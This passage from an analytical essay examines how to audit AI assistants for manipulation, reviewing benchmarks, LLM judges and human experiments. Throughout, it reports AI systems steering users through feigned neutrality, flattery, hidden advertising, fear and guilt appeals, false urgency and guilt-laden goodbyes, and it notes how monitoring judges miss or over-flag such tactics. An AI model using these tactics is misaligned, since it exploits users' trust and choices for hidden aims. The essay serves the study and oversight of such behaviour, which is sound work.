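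GPT-4o also served as the judge. It read the thoughts and the replies and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, for a maximum of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30 points, significantly higher than each of the other nine models. Two strategies never appeared in the 13,000 conversations: flatly denying something the user had said about her own experience, and defending an error after she had pointed it out. Yue and colleagues suggest that ordinary safety training penalises such blatant behaviour.

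Three strategies averaged above 3 points. The assistants won trust through excessive flattery or sympathy, claimed to share the user's goals while steering her elsewhere, and feigned neutrality when they already favoured an answer. An outside auditor who couldn't see the model's thoughts could not have scored any of these by the researchers' rules, because the rules for all three, and eight of the 15 overall, refer to what the model wrote in its thoughts. To count as feigning neutrality, for example, a model must have formed a preference in its thoughts and then presented itself as undecided in its reply, which may look like balanced advice when read alone.

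A benchmark of manipulative techniques thus contains an intent condition, like Renzo's definition. Access to a deployed system's written reasoning would not fully solve the problem of detecting intent. Yue and colleagues instructed every model to write down a strategy for reaching its hidden goal, but a store's assistant has usually received no such instruction, so its reasoning may not include a strategy.

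An auditor who can't read an assistant's thoughts can make up for some of that by querying it. One rule covers an assistant that agrees with a user's mistake after identifying the mistake in its thoughts. The auditor can ask the same question neutrally in a new conversation. If the assistant answers correctly there, ignorance doesn't explain why it agreed with the user. Swapping the brands, as in the comparison with the two warranties, should reveal feigned neutrality. The seven rules that don't mention thoughts are easier to apply, though some of them require outside facts. They cover, among other things, false urgency, borrowed authority, emotional blackmail, and discouraging users from seeking help elsewhere.

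Yue and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with those of fourteen trained annotators, who scored 1,680 of the conversations, two to each conversation. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the judge's mostly fell between 20 and 40. After rescaling every annotator's scores to the same average and spread, the researchers found a correlation of 0.459 between the annotators and the judge. The judge's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones, though the researchers call the correlation strong evidence of consistency. The rescaling also removed any disagreement about how much manipulation there was overall. At best, the judge and the annotators tended to rank conversations in a similar order, but a regulator has to know whether they would agree that a particular conversation was manipulative.

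The judge was probably too ready to find manipulation. Its instructions allowed it to count one extra sympathetic sentence or a seemingly neutral suggestion, and included the line "Do not give 0 lightly!" In a further experiment, the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to give objective, complete information and respect the user's autonomy. Its average scores for making users dependent and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, but its scores for feigned neutrality, vagueness and two other strategies rose. Yue and colleagues think the increases may reflect cautious phrasing rather than harmful manipulation, which would mean the judge was treating caution as a manipulative technique.

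The judge also rated how well the simulated user kept her own judgement. Simulated users kept it better in the groups of conversations with more feigned neutrality (a correlation of 0.34), which is unexpected if feigned neutrality lowers people's guard. These ratings are weak evidence about people, though, because the same judge produced both sets of scores and the researchers had told the simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant hit one of her weaknesses.

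### Labels taken from the manipulator's plan

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface, DISARM, to warn people about manipulation while it was happening. They prompted an AI agent to steer people towards a harmful goal without revealing it, for example by nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Before each reply, the agent planned which of 17 tactics to use, if any, and which of five hidden incentives the reply would serve. DISARM's labels came from that plan. A small tag under a reply marked it as containing emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the incentive behind it.

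The warnings greatly reduced the agent's influence in an experiment with 488 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting. Those who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also rated the agent's advice as more biased, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.3.

This doesn't show that anyone could have produced the labels from the text alone. Smith and colleagues tried to and gave up. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies this way, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.352 and 0.486, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task reached a kappa of only 0.010 to 0.106 with the two researchers, barely better than chance.

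The readers may have missed tactics that were in the text, or some of the tactics may have existed mainly in the agent's plan. Suppose the agent decides to use flattery and then writes "That's a great question." The plan determines the label, but the same words from anyone else would be ordinary politeness. If many of the agent's tactics were like this, a better classifier would help less than Smith and colleagues hope, because the text would not contain the information needed to detect them.

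The experiment also doesn't show which part of the warning protected people, because DISARM disclosed the agent's hidden incentive along with its tactics, and the researchers did not test the two separately. Learning that an adviser wants you to take risks with your savings may be enough to make you discount the advice, even if you don't know that its last message appealed to your fear of missing out. The control group saw no warnings, so the study can't show whether inaccurate tags would have worked just as well.

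### How many flags would be right

As with Pi and colleagues' detector, the share of a judge's flags that are correct depends on how rare manipulation is. Suppose a judge catches 80% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If an auditor runs it on 10,000 messages from the store's assistant, of which 1% are manipulative, it flags 80 of the 100 manipulative messages and 495 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of its 575 flags, or about 14%, are correct.

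In general, if a share $p$ of messages is manipulative, and the judge catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the proportion of correct flags is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

The table gives this proportion for a judge that catches 80% of manipulative messages.

| Manipulative messages | Correct flags if it wrongly flags 5% | Correct flags if it wrongly flags 0.5% |
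|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 62% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 95% |

Reducing false flags helps far more than catching the last 20% of manipulative messages. If 1 message in 100 is manipulative, a judge that catches every one but wrongly flags 5% of the rest is right in only 17% of its flags. Instructions like "Do not give 0 lightly!" are therefore a poor choice for checking a deployed assistant, though they may suit a benchmark where every model has a hidden goal and the main aim is to compare models.

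Even if individual flags are unreliable, an auditor could use the total to estimate how often the assistant manipulates by subtracting the false flags she expects, but she would need to know their rate very precisely. If the judge wrongly flagged 5.75% of harmless messages instead of 5%, it would produce the same 575 flags from an assistant that never manipulated anyone. Testing the judge on 1,000 messages known to be harmless would estimate the rate only to within about 1.4 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish 5% from 5.75%.

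Comparisons between groups are more robust to the judge's errors. Suppose the assistant sends manipulative messages to 5% of hurried shoppers and 1% of patient ones. Of every 10,000 messages to each group, the judge will flag about 875 to hurried shoppers and 575 to patient ones. Most of the flags are wrong in both groups, but the errors largely cancel, and the difference of 300 is far too large to be chance. The comparison works only if the judge makes mistakes equally often with both groups. An honest reply to someone in a hurry is likely to mention time, so a judge looking for false urgency may well wrongly flag more replies to hurried shoppers. People would have to read a sample of the flagged messages from each group to check for this.

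### A frightening truth and a helpful plan

Suppose the grinder's motor can overheat and has started several fires. The store's assistant writes to everyone who bought one: "Unplug it immediately, or you could lose your home." The message is true and works largely through fear. It hides nothing and helps people respond to an excellent reason, so only the definition based on non-rational influence risks counting it as manipulation.

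A judge with a checklist might still flag the warning about the motor. Yue and colleagues define false urgency as creating "groundless panic" about time limits, scarcity or missed opportunities. But their more detailed scoring rule describes pressure, such as "must act immediately", that leaves the user no time to reflect, and it doesn't repeat that the pressure must be groundless. The warning fits that rule closely. A judge that also checks for groundlessness would still have difficulty if it saw only the conversation, because whether the warning is groundless depends on the state of the motor.

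The auditor therefore needs the safety record as well as the text. She can also ask the assistant about a grinder with a sound motor. If the warning disappears, it depends on the danger, but if the assistant tells everyone that their appliances may burn the house down, something is wrong even though one of the warnings is true. Exaggeration is harder to judge. If the motor had started one fire in a million grinders, the message would still be literally true, but most people would say it was meant to frighten them, or at least frightened them too much. The auditor can't use a list of cues to decide how much fear a given risk deserves.

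The opposite failure occurs when a manipulative message contains no cue. In one of Gorin's cases, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he earns your trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that are easy to check. But he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating you all along, and that you would be right to say so if you read his diary.

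An assistant could follow the same plan. For two months it recommends cheap filters, admits that a rival's kettle is better and talks the shopper out of an unnecessary repair, all so that she will believe what it says about the grinder. The trust-building strategies on Yue and colleagues' list don't apply, because they require things like unrealistic praise, exaggerated sympathy or an insincere concession. Selective truth-telling leaves a pattern in what the assistant omits, but this assistant omits nothing and sends only messages that an honest adviser would send.

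If Gorin is right about the man with the diary, no process-based criterion can give the correct verdict, because the process was the same as in honest advice and only the plan differed. A defender of such criteria can reasonably reply that Gorin is wrong, because you received two months of good advice, and the man's plan reflects badly on him without making that advice manipulative. Even an auditor who agrees with the defender has a problem when the assistant does go through with the lie. A judge that scores one message at a time will score the false claim about stock without the two months of good advice that made the shopper believe it, so the auditor has to give the judge the whole history.

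## Definitions that rest on the outcome, and tests for effects

An assistant that earns a shopper's trust with good advice before it lies to her will pass most tests of its messages. An auditor could instead check what the shopper now believes, what she bought and whether she is worse off. Two philosophical definitions lend some support to this approach, though neither counts every effect on a person as manipulation.

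Under Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition, manipulation makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for such states. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the definition also requires that the shortfall be of a kind that typically goes against her self-interest, or probably does in her present situation. For example, an inflated belief in her own willpower may usually do a person good, but not when she is about to sign a three-year gym contract. The definition doesn't require the influencer to want the shortfall or know about it.

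Robert Noggle's 1996 definition covered attempts to manipulate, but his 2025 Mistake Account defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. When the manipulator uses trickery, the mistake is a faulty mental state, such as a false belief. When the manipulator uses pressure, it is akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. A father makes this second kind of mistake if he thinks his daughter shouldn't have a new phone but buys her one after a week of nagging.

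The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia, which means acting against one's best judgement. A father whose daughter keeps nagging him for a phone may sensibly decide that buying it is worth it for some peace. He then acts on his best judgement, even though she has nagged him into it.

The Mistake Account is also partly process-based, because the influence has to work through the mistake. If a shopper falsely believes that only two grinders are left but buys one for its warranty, her mistake did not cause her choice.

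### Changed choices, worse reasoning and harm

Efficacy measures how much people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a baseline. Barnhill and Noggle look more narrowly for a belief, feeling or choice that is defective by some standard. Harm is a third outcome, and any of the three can occur without the others.

Suppose a shopper learns that the cheaper grinder has the longer warranty and switches to it. Her choice has changed and her reasoning has improved. Another shopper believes the false stock count but buys the grinder she would have bought anyway, so she has lost nothing. A third buys on accurate advice, and the motor burns out within a month. She has lost money although her reasoning was sound.

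| Outcome | Evidence an auditor could collect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changed belief or choice | Sales with and without the message | Whether good reasons produced the change |
| Worse reasoning | Shoppers' answers when asked how many grinders are left, checked against the stock | Whether the false belief affected what they bought |
| Harm | Returns, debts and later regret | Whether the message caused the loss |

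Akrasia (acting against one's own better judgment) is harder to measure than a false belief. An auditor could ask shoppers which grinder they think is the better buy and count how many choose a different one, but the question might make them choose more carefully.

### Good persuasion, failed attempts and kind manipulation

Good persuasion also changes minds, so a test that measured only efficacy would rate an excellent teacher as highly manipulative. Barnhill and Noggle avoid this by requiring a shortfall or a mistake, but someone then has to decide what counts as one, as with Hanna's test. Experimenters usually avoid this second problem by inventing choices in which one option is clearly worse.

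An effect-based criterion also misses failed attempts, such as a false stock count that doesn't influence the shopper. One reply is that "manipulate" works like "persuade", since you haven't persuaded someone who remains unconvinced, even if you tried. This is reasonable as a point about language, but an auditor who wants to report an attempt then needs evidence of an aim. She does better to judge the message by its effect on everyone who reads it. A message that misleads three shoppers in a hundred has an effect, even though the other ninety-seven are not influenced. The drawback is that some people have to read the message before she can object to it.

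Manipulation that helps its target is the most serious problem for a criterion based on harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He leaves her better off and helps her keep to her decision, but it would have been better to find another way, which suggests that he did manipulate her. Few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms.

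The Mistake Account can include Irving because it doesn't mention harm. Barnhill's definition can include him because of the word "typically". If he exaggerates the danger, he gives Tonya an unwarranted fear, and unwarranted fears usually go against people's interests even if this one helps her. But whether Barnhill's definition includes him depends on how one describes the tactic. Frightening people with exaggerations typically goes against their interests, whereas frightening them out of returning to abusers may not. An auditor would have to make the same choice in describing a health app that exaggerates the risks of skipping medication.

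### Choosing a baseline

Measuring a recommender's effect on a user's tastes requires a baseline, because tastes also change without software's influence. Comparing the user's tastes before and after using the recommender therefore attributes too much of the change to it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, would ideally compare the user with someone who could see all the available content and fully control how their own tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they instead use a recommender that shows items at random, and call the preference changes under it *natural preference shifts*.

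Their measure asks how well the items a user picks would suit the tastes she would otherwise have had:

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t - x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item she chooses at time $t$, $u_t$ is her taste under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is her taste in the comparison case. Each product measures how much she values the item. A large $D$ means she enjoys these items mainly because the recommender has changed her taste.

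Carroll and colleagues tried this on simulated users, using both natural shifts and the users' initial tastes as baselines. The table shows the total value of the chosen items, measured by each standard.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Seeks long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
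| Seeks long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that sought long-term engagement scored highest when judged by the tastes it had produced and lowest when judged by either of the other two sets of tastes. The ranking was the same under both of those comparisons. However, the simulation was designed so that this kind of recommender would gain by changing people's tastes, so the result doesn't show how often real recommenders gain this way.

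Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, explain why designers cannot easily define good and bad outcomes instead of using a baseline. They call part of the world a *delicate state* if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers may disagree about which beliefs are better, and it may be unethical to train a system to produce the ones they prefer.

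Their solution is to train the system as though its actions had no effect on the delicate state, which removes the incentive to control it. The designer must then choose an assumption about how that state would have developed. The designer can simulate it under a trusted default system, use a rule for how it normally changes, or hold it fixed, much as Everitt and colleagues did with a model of a user's original preferences. In a simulated recommender, all three methods slowed the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts.

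None of them stopped the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat, so a random feed is an imperfect substitute for having no system. The result also shows that removing an incentive doesn't remove the effect, so an audit of training incentives could clear a system that still changes people.

In these simulations the choice of baseline mattered little, but it can reverse a verdict. Suppose an auditor follows shoppers who have set themselves a budget and counts how many overspend. With the store's assistant, 33 in 100 do. The invented figures for the alternatives are:

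| Baseline | Overspend without the store's assistant | Apparent effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A plain catalogue with no assistant | 30 in 100 | 3 more overspend |
| Products in random order | 38 in 100 | 5 fewer overspend |
| A rival store's assistant | 45 in 100 | 12 fewer overspend |

The store will want the auditor to compare its assistant with a rival's. That comparison may help a shopper decide where to shop, but the store's assistant can be manipulative even if the rival's is more so. A regulator deciding whether stores should have such assistants at all could reasonably compare the assistant with the catalogue. To measure the effect of "Only two left", the auditor should compare the assistant with an otherwise identical version that omits that line.

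### Experiments on harmful choices and hidden advertising

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether a chatbot could move people towards bad choices. Each of the 233 participants considered three invented requests for advice about either financial or emotional problems. In one, a person wanted a fitness tracker, and in another, a person had quarrelled with a close friend.

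Every request came with four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The harmful products included one that probably did not exist, one that cost more than the person's budget, and one that was cheap at first but required a subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an agent based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

The neutral agent had instructions to help the user without bias. A second agent had a hidden objective that gave it 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. A third had the same objective and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. The table shows the share of cases in which participants switched.

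| Participants switched to | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful financial option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| The best financial option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| A harmful emotional option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| The best emotional option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

For harmful financial switches, the paper's abstract instead gives 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden objective. The table's figures fit the effect size the researchers report.

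The hidden objective had a large effect, but much more on the type of change participants made than on how often they changed. On financial questions, participants switched choices in 60% of cases with the neutral agent and 67% with the agent that had only a hidden objective, so an auditor who counted every changed choice would have found the two agents nearly alike.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, because the list of strategies added almost nothing to the number of harmful switches. This slightly overstates the result, since the second agent, which didn't have the list, was still instructed to consider the participant's psychological vulnerabilities and choose a strategy. The experiment shows that GPT-4o didn't need a list of manipulation strategies, but it doesn't show that a commercial preference alone would have had the same effect.

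The participants were also choosing for an imaginary person and had nothing to lose, so the experiment measured preferences for options that the researchers had classified as harmful, not actual harm. It had no group without an agent, so it can't show whether the neutral agent caused the harmful switches among the participants who used it. The researchers suspect that biases in GPT-4o may have contributed to those switches.

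People may fail to notice a commercial aim even when a label discloses it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred users' interests and personality from their messages, chose a product related to the conversation, and worked it into the reply. Their 179 participants used a version with no advertising, unlabelled advertising or labelled advertising. Even among those who used the labelled version, 49% noticed no advertisements. Some participants noticed the products but didn't think of them as advertisements.

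In a study by Tang and colleagues, participants rated replies with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than replies without advertising. Once they learned about the advertising, they called the practice manipulative and deceptive. The study examined what people noticed and thought, so it is better evidence that the advertising was hidden than that it led anyone to buy anything.

Both experiments also show why an auditor shouldn't rely on customer satisfaction. In the financial half of the study by Sabour and colleagues, 87% of participants described the agent as helpful when it had only a hidden objective. Adding the strategies didn't cause more harmful switches, but it did make people more suspicious, with 29% mentioning unprompted signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% when the agent had only the objective.

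### The cost of detecting a small effect

Suppose the grinder message raises the share of shoppers who buy from 30% to 33%. An auditor wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. The number of people she needs in each group is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.30(0.70)+0.33(0.67)\right]}{(0.33-0.30)^2}\approx 3{,}755$$

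The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. She needs about 3,750 people in each group, or 7,500 in total. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a rise of 1.5 points would require nearly 15,000 people per group. A difference as large as that between 28.3% and 61.4% would require only 32 per group, if each person made one choice.

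A large store could collect 7,500 visits quickly and may already have done so. The A/B test that selected the message compared sales with and without it, so the store's records may contain the efficacy figure the auditor wants. Those records would not show whether shoppers believed something false or regretted the purchase.

An auditor with only query access can send the assistant thousands of messages cheaply, but she can't randomly choose which of the store's real customers see the message. She could recruit people to use a copy of the shop and show the message to half of them. Google DeepMind has run trials that measured techniques and effects together, but few outside auditors have a developer's budget. People spending imaginary money may also feel less hurried than real shoppers, so the test may underestimate the effect.

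### From a group to one shopper

If 30 shoppers in 100 buy without the message and 33 buy with it, the message has changed some people's choices. If it puts nobody off, about three of the 33 buyers bought because of it, and the other 30 would have bought anyway. The sales figures don't identify those three, so an official who receives a complaint from one of the 33 can't conclude from the experiment that the message changed her choice.

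The message may also deter some people from buying. If it drives away two shoppers who would have bought, it must have led five others to buy to produce the same net gain of three. An average effect of zero can even hide large effects on individuals, for example if the message hurries ten people into buying and annoys ten others who would have bought into leaving.

A larger effect provides more information about each person, but still not enough to identify who was affected. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the rate of harmful financial switches was 33.1 percentage points higher with the agent that had only a hidden objective than with the neutral agent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 54% of the harmful switches in the hidden-objective group (33.1 out of 61.4) would not have happened with the neutral agent. Some of the rest might have happened anyway. Identifying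 which switches the agent caused would require seeing the same person make the same decision for the first time with each agent.

Even if an auditor knew that the message had caused a particular purchase, she would still have to show that it did so by manipulation. If the law counts only significant harm, she also can't rely on the average loss, because one shopper may suffer a severe loss while everyone else's losses are trivial.

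### Evidence from conversation logs

Conversation logs contain real decisions, and sometimes people describe what happened afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It examined *situational disempowerment*, the extent to which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

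Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a delusion or a user leaving a moral judgement to the assistant. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

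The researchers separately counted *actualised* disempowerment, which required signs that disempowerment had occurred. They found actualised distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. In some of these conversations, people had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, for example by ending relationships. In others, people had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actualised distortion of value judgements, but they don't take this as evidence that none occurred.

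Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably underestimates. Someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude, and most of the people who had adopted false beliefs still held them. These are good reasons to expect missed cases, but wrongly flagged conversations also matter when the behaviour is this rare. One wrong flag in every 5,000 conversations could account for all of the roughly 270 distorted actions.

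The researchers report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human rating. But the scale had only four levels, from none to severe, so a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". This check can't show that wrong flags are rare enough.

Logs also don't show what would have happened without the AI. A man who sent his former partner an angry message drafted by Claude might have written something worse himself. Among conversations that users had given feedback on, the researchers saw moderate or severe potential become more common, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. They don't attribute the increase to the models, because the kinds of people giving feedback, or their trust in AI, may have changed. Users also gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential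 more often than average, which is another sign that approval is a poor test for harm.

The logs also don't show that Claude manipulated anyone. Users often asked it to confirm their suspicions or to write the whole message, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a draft can misrepresent someone's views through error as well as manipulation. Logs are more useful for choosing what to test. An auditor who knew that people often asked an assistant for messages to send to former partners could run an experiment on those requests. She would probably need the company's help to learn what people ask for, because the conversations are private and even the researchers worked largely from summaries of groups of them.

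## Experiments that measured techniques and effects together

If manipulative cues reliably changed people's minds, an auditor could count the cues in an assistant's messages instead of running expensive experiments with human participants. Testing whether they do requires measuring both the cues and their effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google DeepMind, where the lead researchers work. The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India, and each considered a question about public policy, finance or health.

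### Three conditions and eight cues

Each participant first rated a view or preference from 0 to 100, such as an American's support for letting the police use live facial recognition in public. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups. Two groups discussed the question for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In the *explicit steering* condition, the researchers also instructed Gemini to use specific manipulative cues. In the *non-explicit steering* condition, they didn't ask for cues and instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The third group turned over cards with written arguments, which also favoured one side.

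Afterwards, participants gave a new rating and made choices that seemed to involve real money. In public policy, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In health, they compared two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. Finance and health participants could also ask to consult an adviser. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and disclosed this at the end.

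The researchers measured changes of belief in two ways. Participants *flipped* if they began on the opposite side from the model or cards and crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who began neutral or already in agreement *strengthened* their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counts as a change, but a move from 60 to 78 doesn't.

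The eight cues come from the taxonomy in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an outside group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around a person, casting doubt on that person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The researchers used an LLM judge to look for these cues in Gemini's replies about public policy. They didn't count cues in finance or health because they had validated the judge only on public policy.

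On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the judge was right 94.8% of the time, and 92.8% of its flags were correct. The researchers also built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On that set, the judge matched people's labels only 57.3% of the time, and 69.9% of its flags were correct. On a small sample of these hard cases, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15, where 0 again means chance, and agreement between experts and laypeople was −0.046. Akbulut and colleagues think the judge may have captured a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have, but 0.15 is still very low. One difficulty may be that an appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, and the text alone may not show whether it does, as with the overheating grinder.

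### More cues, but similar effects

In public policy, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one cue under explicit steering, and 8.8% did under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt. The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
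|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: flipped belief | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
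| Health: flipped belief | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In public policy, both Gemini groups changed their beliefs and signed petitions significantly more often than the card group, but did not donate significantly more often. The two Gemini groups did not differ significantly on any measure. An auditor who only counted cues would have rated one version of Gemini more than three times as manipulative as the other, a difference that would hardly have shown up in measurements of belief change.

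Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy. Their evidence comes mostly from public policy, the only area where they counted cues. In health, explicit steering flipped significantly more beliefs than non-explicit steering, and it strengthened significantly more beliefs in both health and finance. If explicit steering also produced more cues in those two areas, then more cues went with larger effects there.

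But the cues may not explain those differences. Health participants rated Gemini as more knowledgeable under explicit steering (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8) and more helpful. In public policy, where the two versions had similar effects, participants rated them as about equally knowledgeable. The explicitly steered version may have persuaded more people in health because it was a better conversation partner, although people may also think more highly of a chatbot that has persuaded them. The ban on deception in the non-explicit condition could also explain the differences.

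Gemini was least effective in health, and under non-explicit steering it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants found it repetitive, and the researchers suggest this may be because safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

The comparison with the cards can't show how much of Gemini's influence was manipulation. No group talked to an honest, even-handed chatbot, so the effect of manipulative cues can't be separated from the effect of discussing a question with a chatbot that responds. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure *persuasive* efficacy. The cards also used some emotional pressure. One told Indian participants that giving gig workers employee status "could wipe out livelihoods for millions of low-skilled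 youth." The judge might well have flagged that as an appeal to fear if Gemini had written it, but it read only Gemini's replies.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In public policy and health, participants in India more often signed petitions, asked for advice or paid, but less often strengthened their beliefs. British and American participants differed significantly in only five of 12 comparisons. The researchers sensibly recommend testing a model in the countries where people will use it, but these comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, so the higher rate of petition signing in India doesn't show that Gemini had more influence there. The policies also differed, with farm subsidies among the topics in India and taxes on private schools among those in the UK. An auditor would have to measure an assistant's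 effect against a baseline in each country to find out whether it has more influence in one than in another.

### Which cues went with changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether particular cues were associated with particular outcomes. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. No cue was significantly associated with signing or donating. In its summary of the research, Google DeepMind (2026) suggests that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes, but says more research is needed.

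Caution about treating the correlation as causal is justified because Gemini chose when to use each cue. If it appealed to fear when people were resisting, their resistance would explain both the appeals and their failure to change their minds. The correlation would then be negative even if fear persuaded a few people who would otherwise not have changed their minds. To measure the effect of appeals to fear, researchers have to randomly assign who receives them.

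### Saying goodbye to a companion app

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, ran this kind of experiment on the messages that chatbots send when a user says goodbye. They first audited six popular companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends, partners or supporters. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges with a chatbot, and the researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app this way, which an auditor with query access could also do.

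Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. Two of the researchers coded the replies, and their agreement was at least 0.91 for every app, far higher than in the hard cases from the Gemini study. Their task was easier because they judged only replies to a goodbye and used categories they had developed from the same material. An auditor may get more reliable counts by looking for a few tactics at one point in a conversation than by searching whole transcripts for manipulation in general.

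In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the study and then said goodbye to it. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the apps, chosen at random. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The experiment didn't include the rarest tactic, ignoring the goodbye.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
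|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| The chatbot will suffer if the user leaves | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| The user owes the chatbot an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| The user will miss something | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| The chatbot won't let the user go | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation significantly longer than the neutral farewell did. The most effective was a hint that they would miss something ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), which worked by making them curious. It was only the fourth most common tactic in the apps. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that this hint had about the same effect after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

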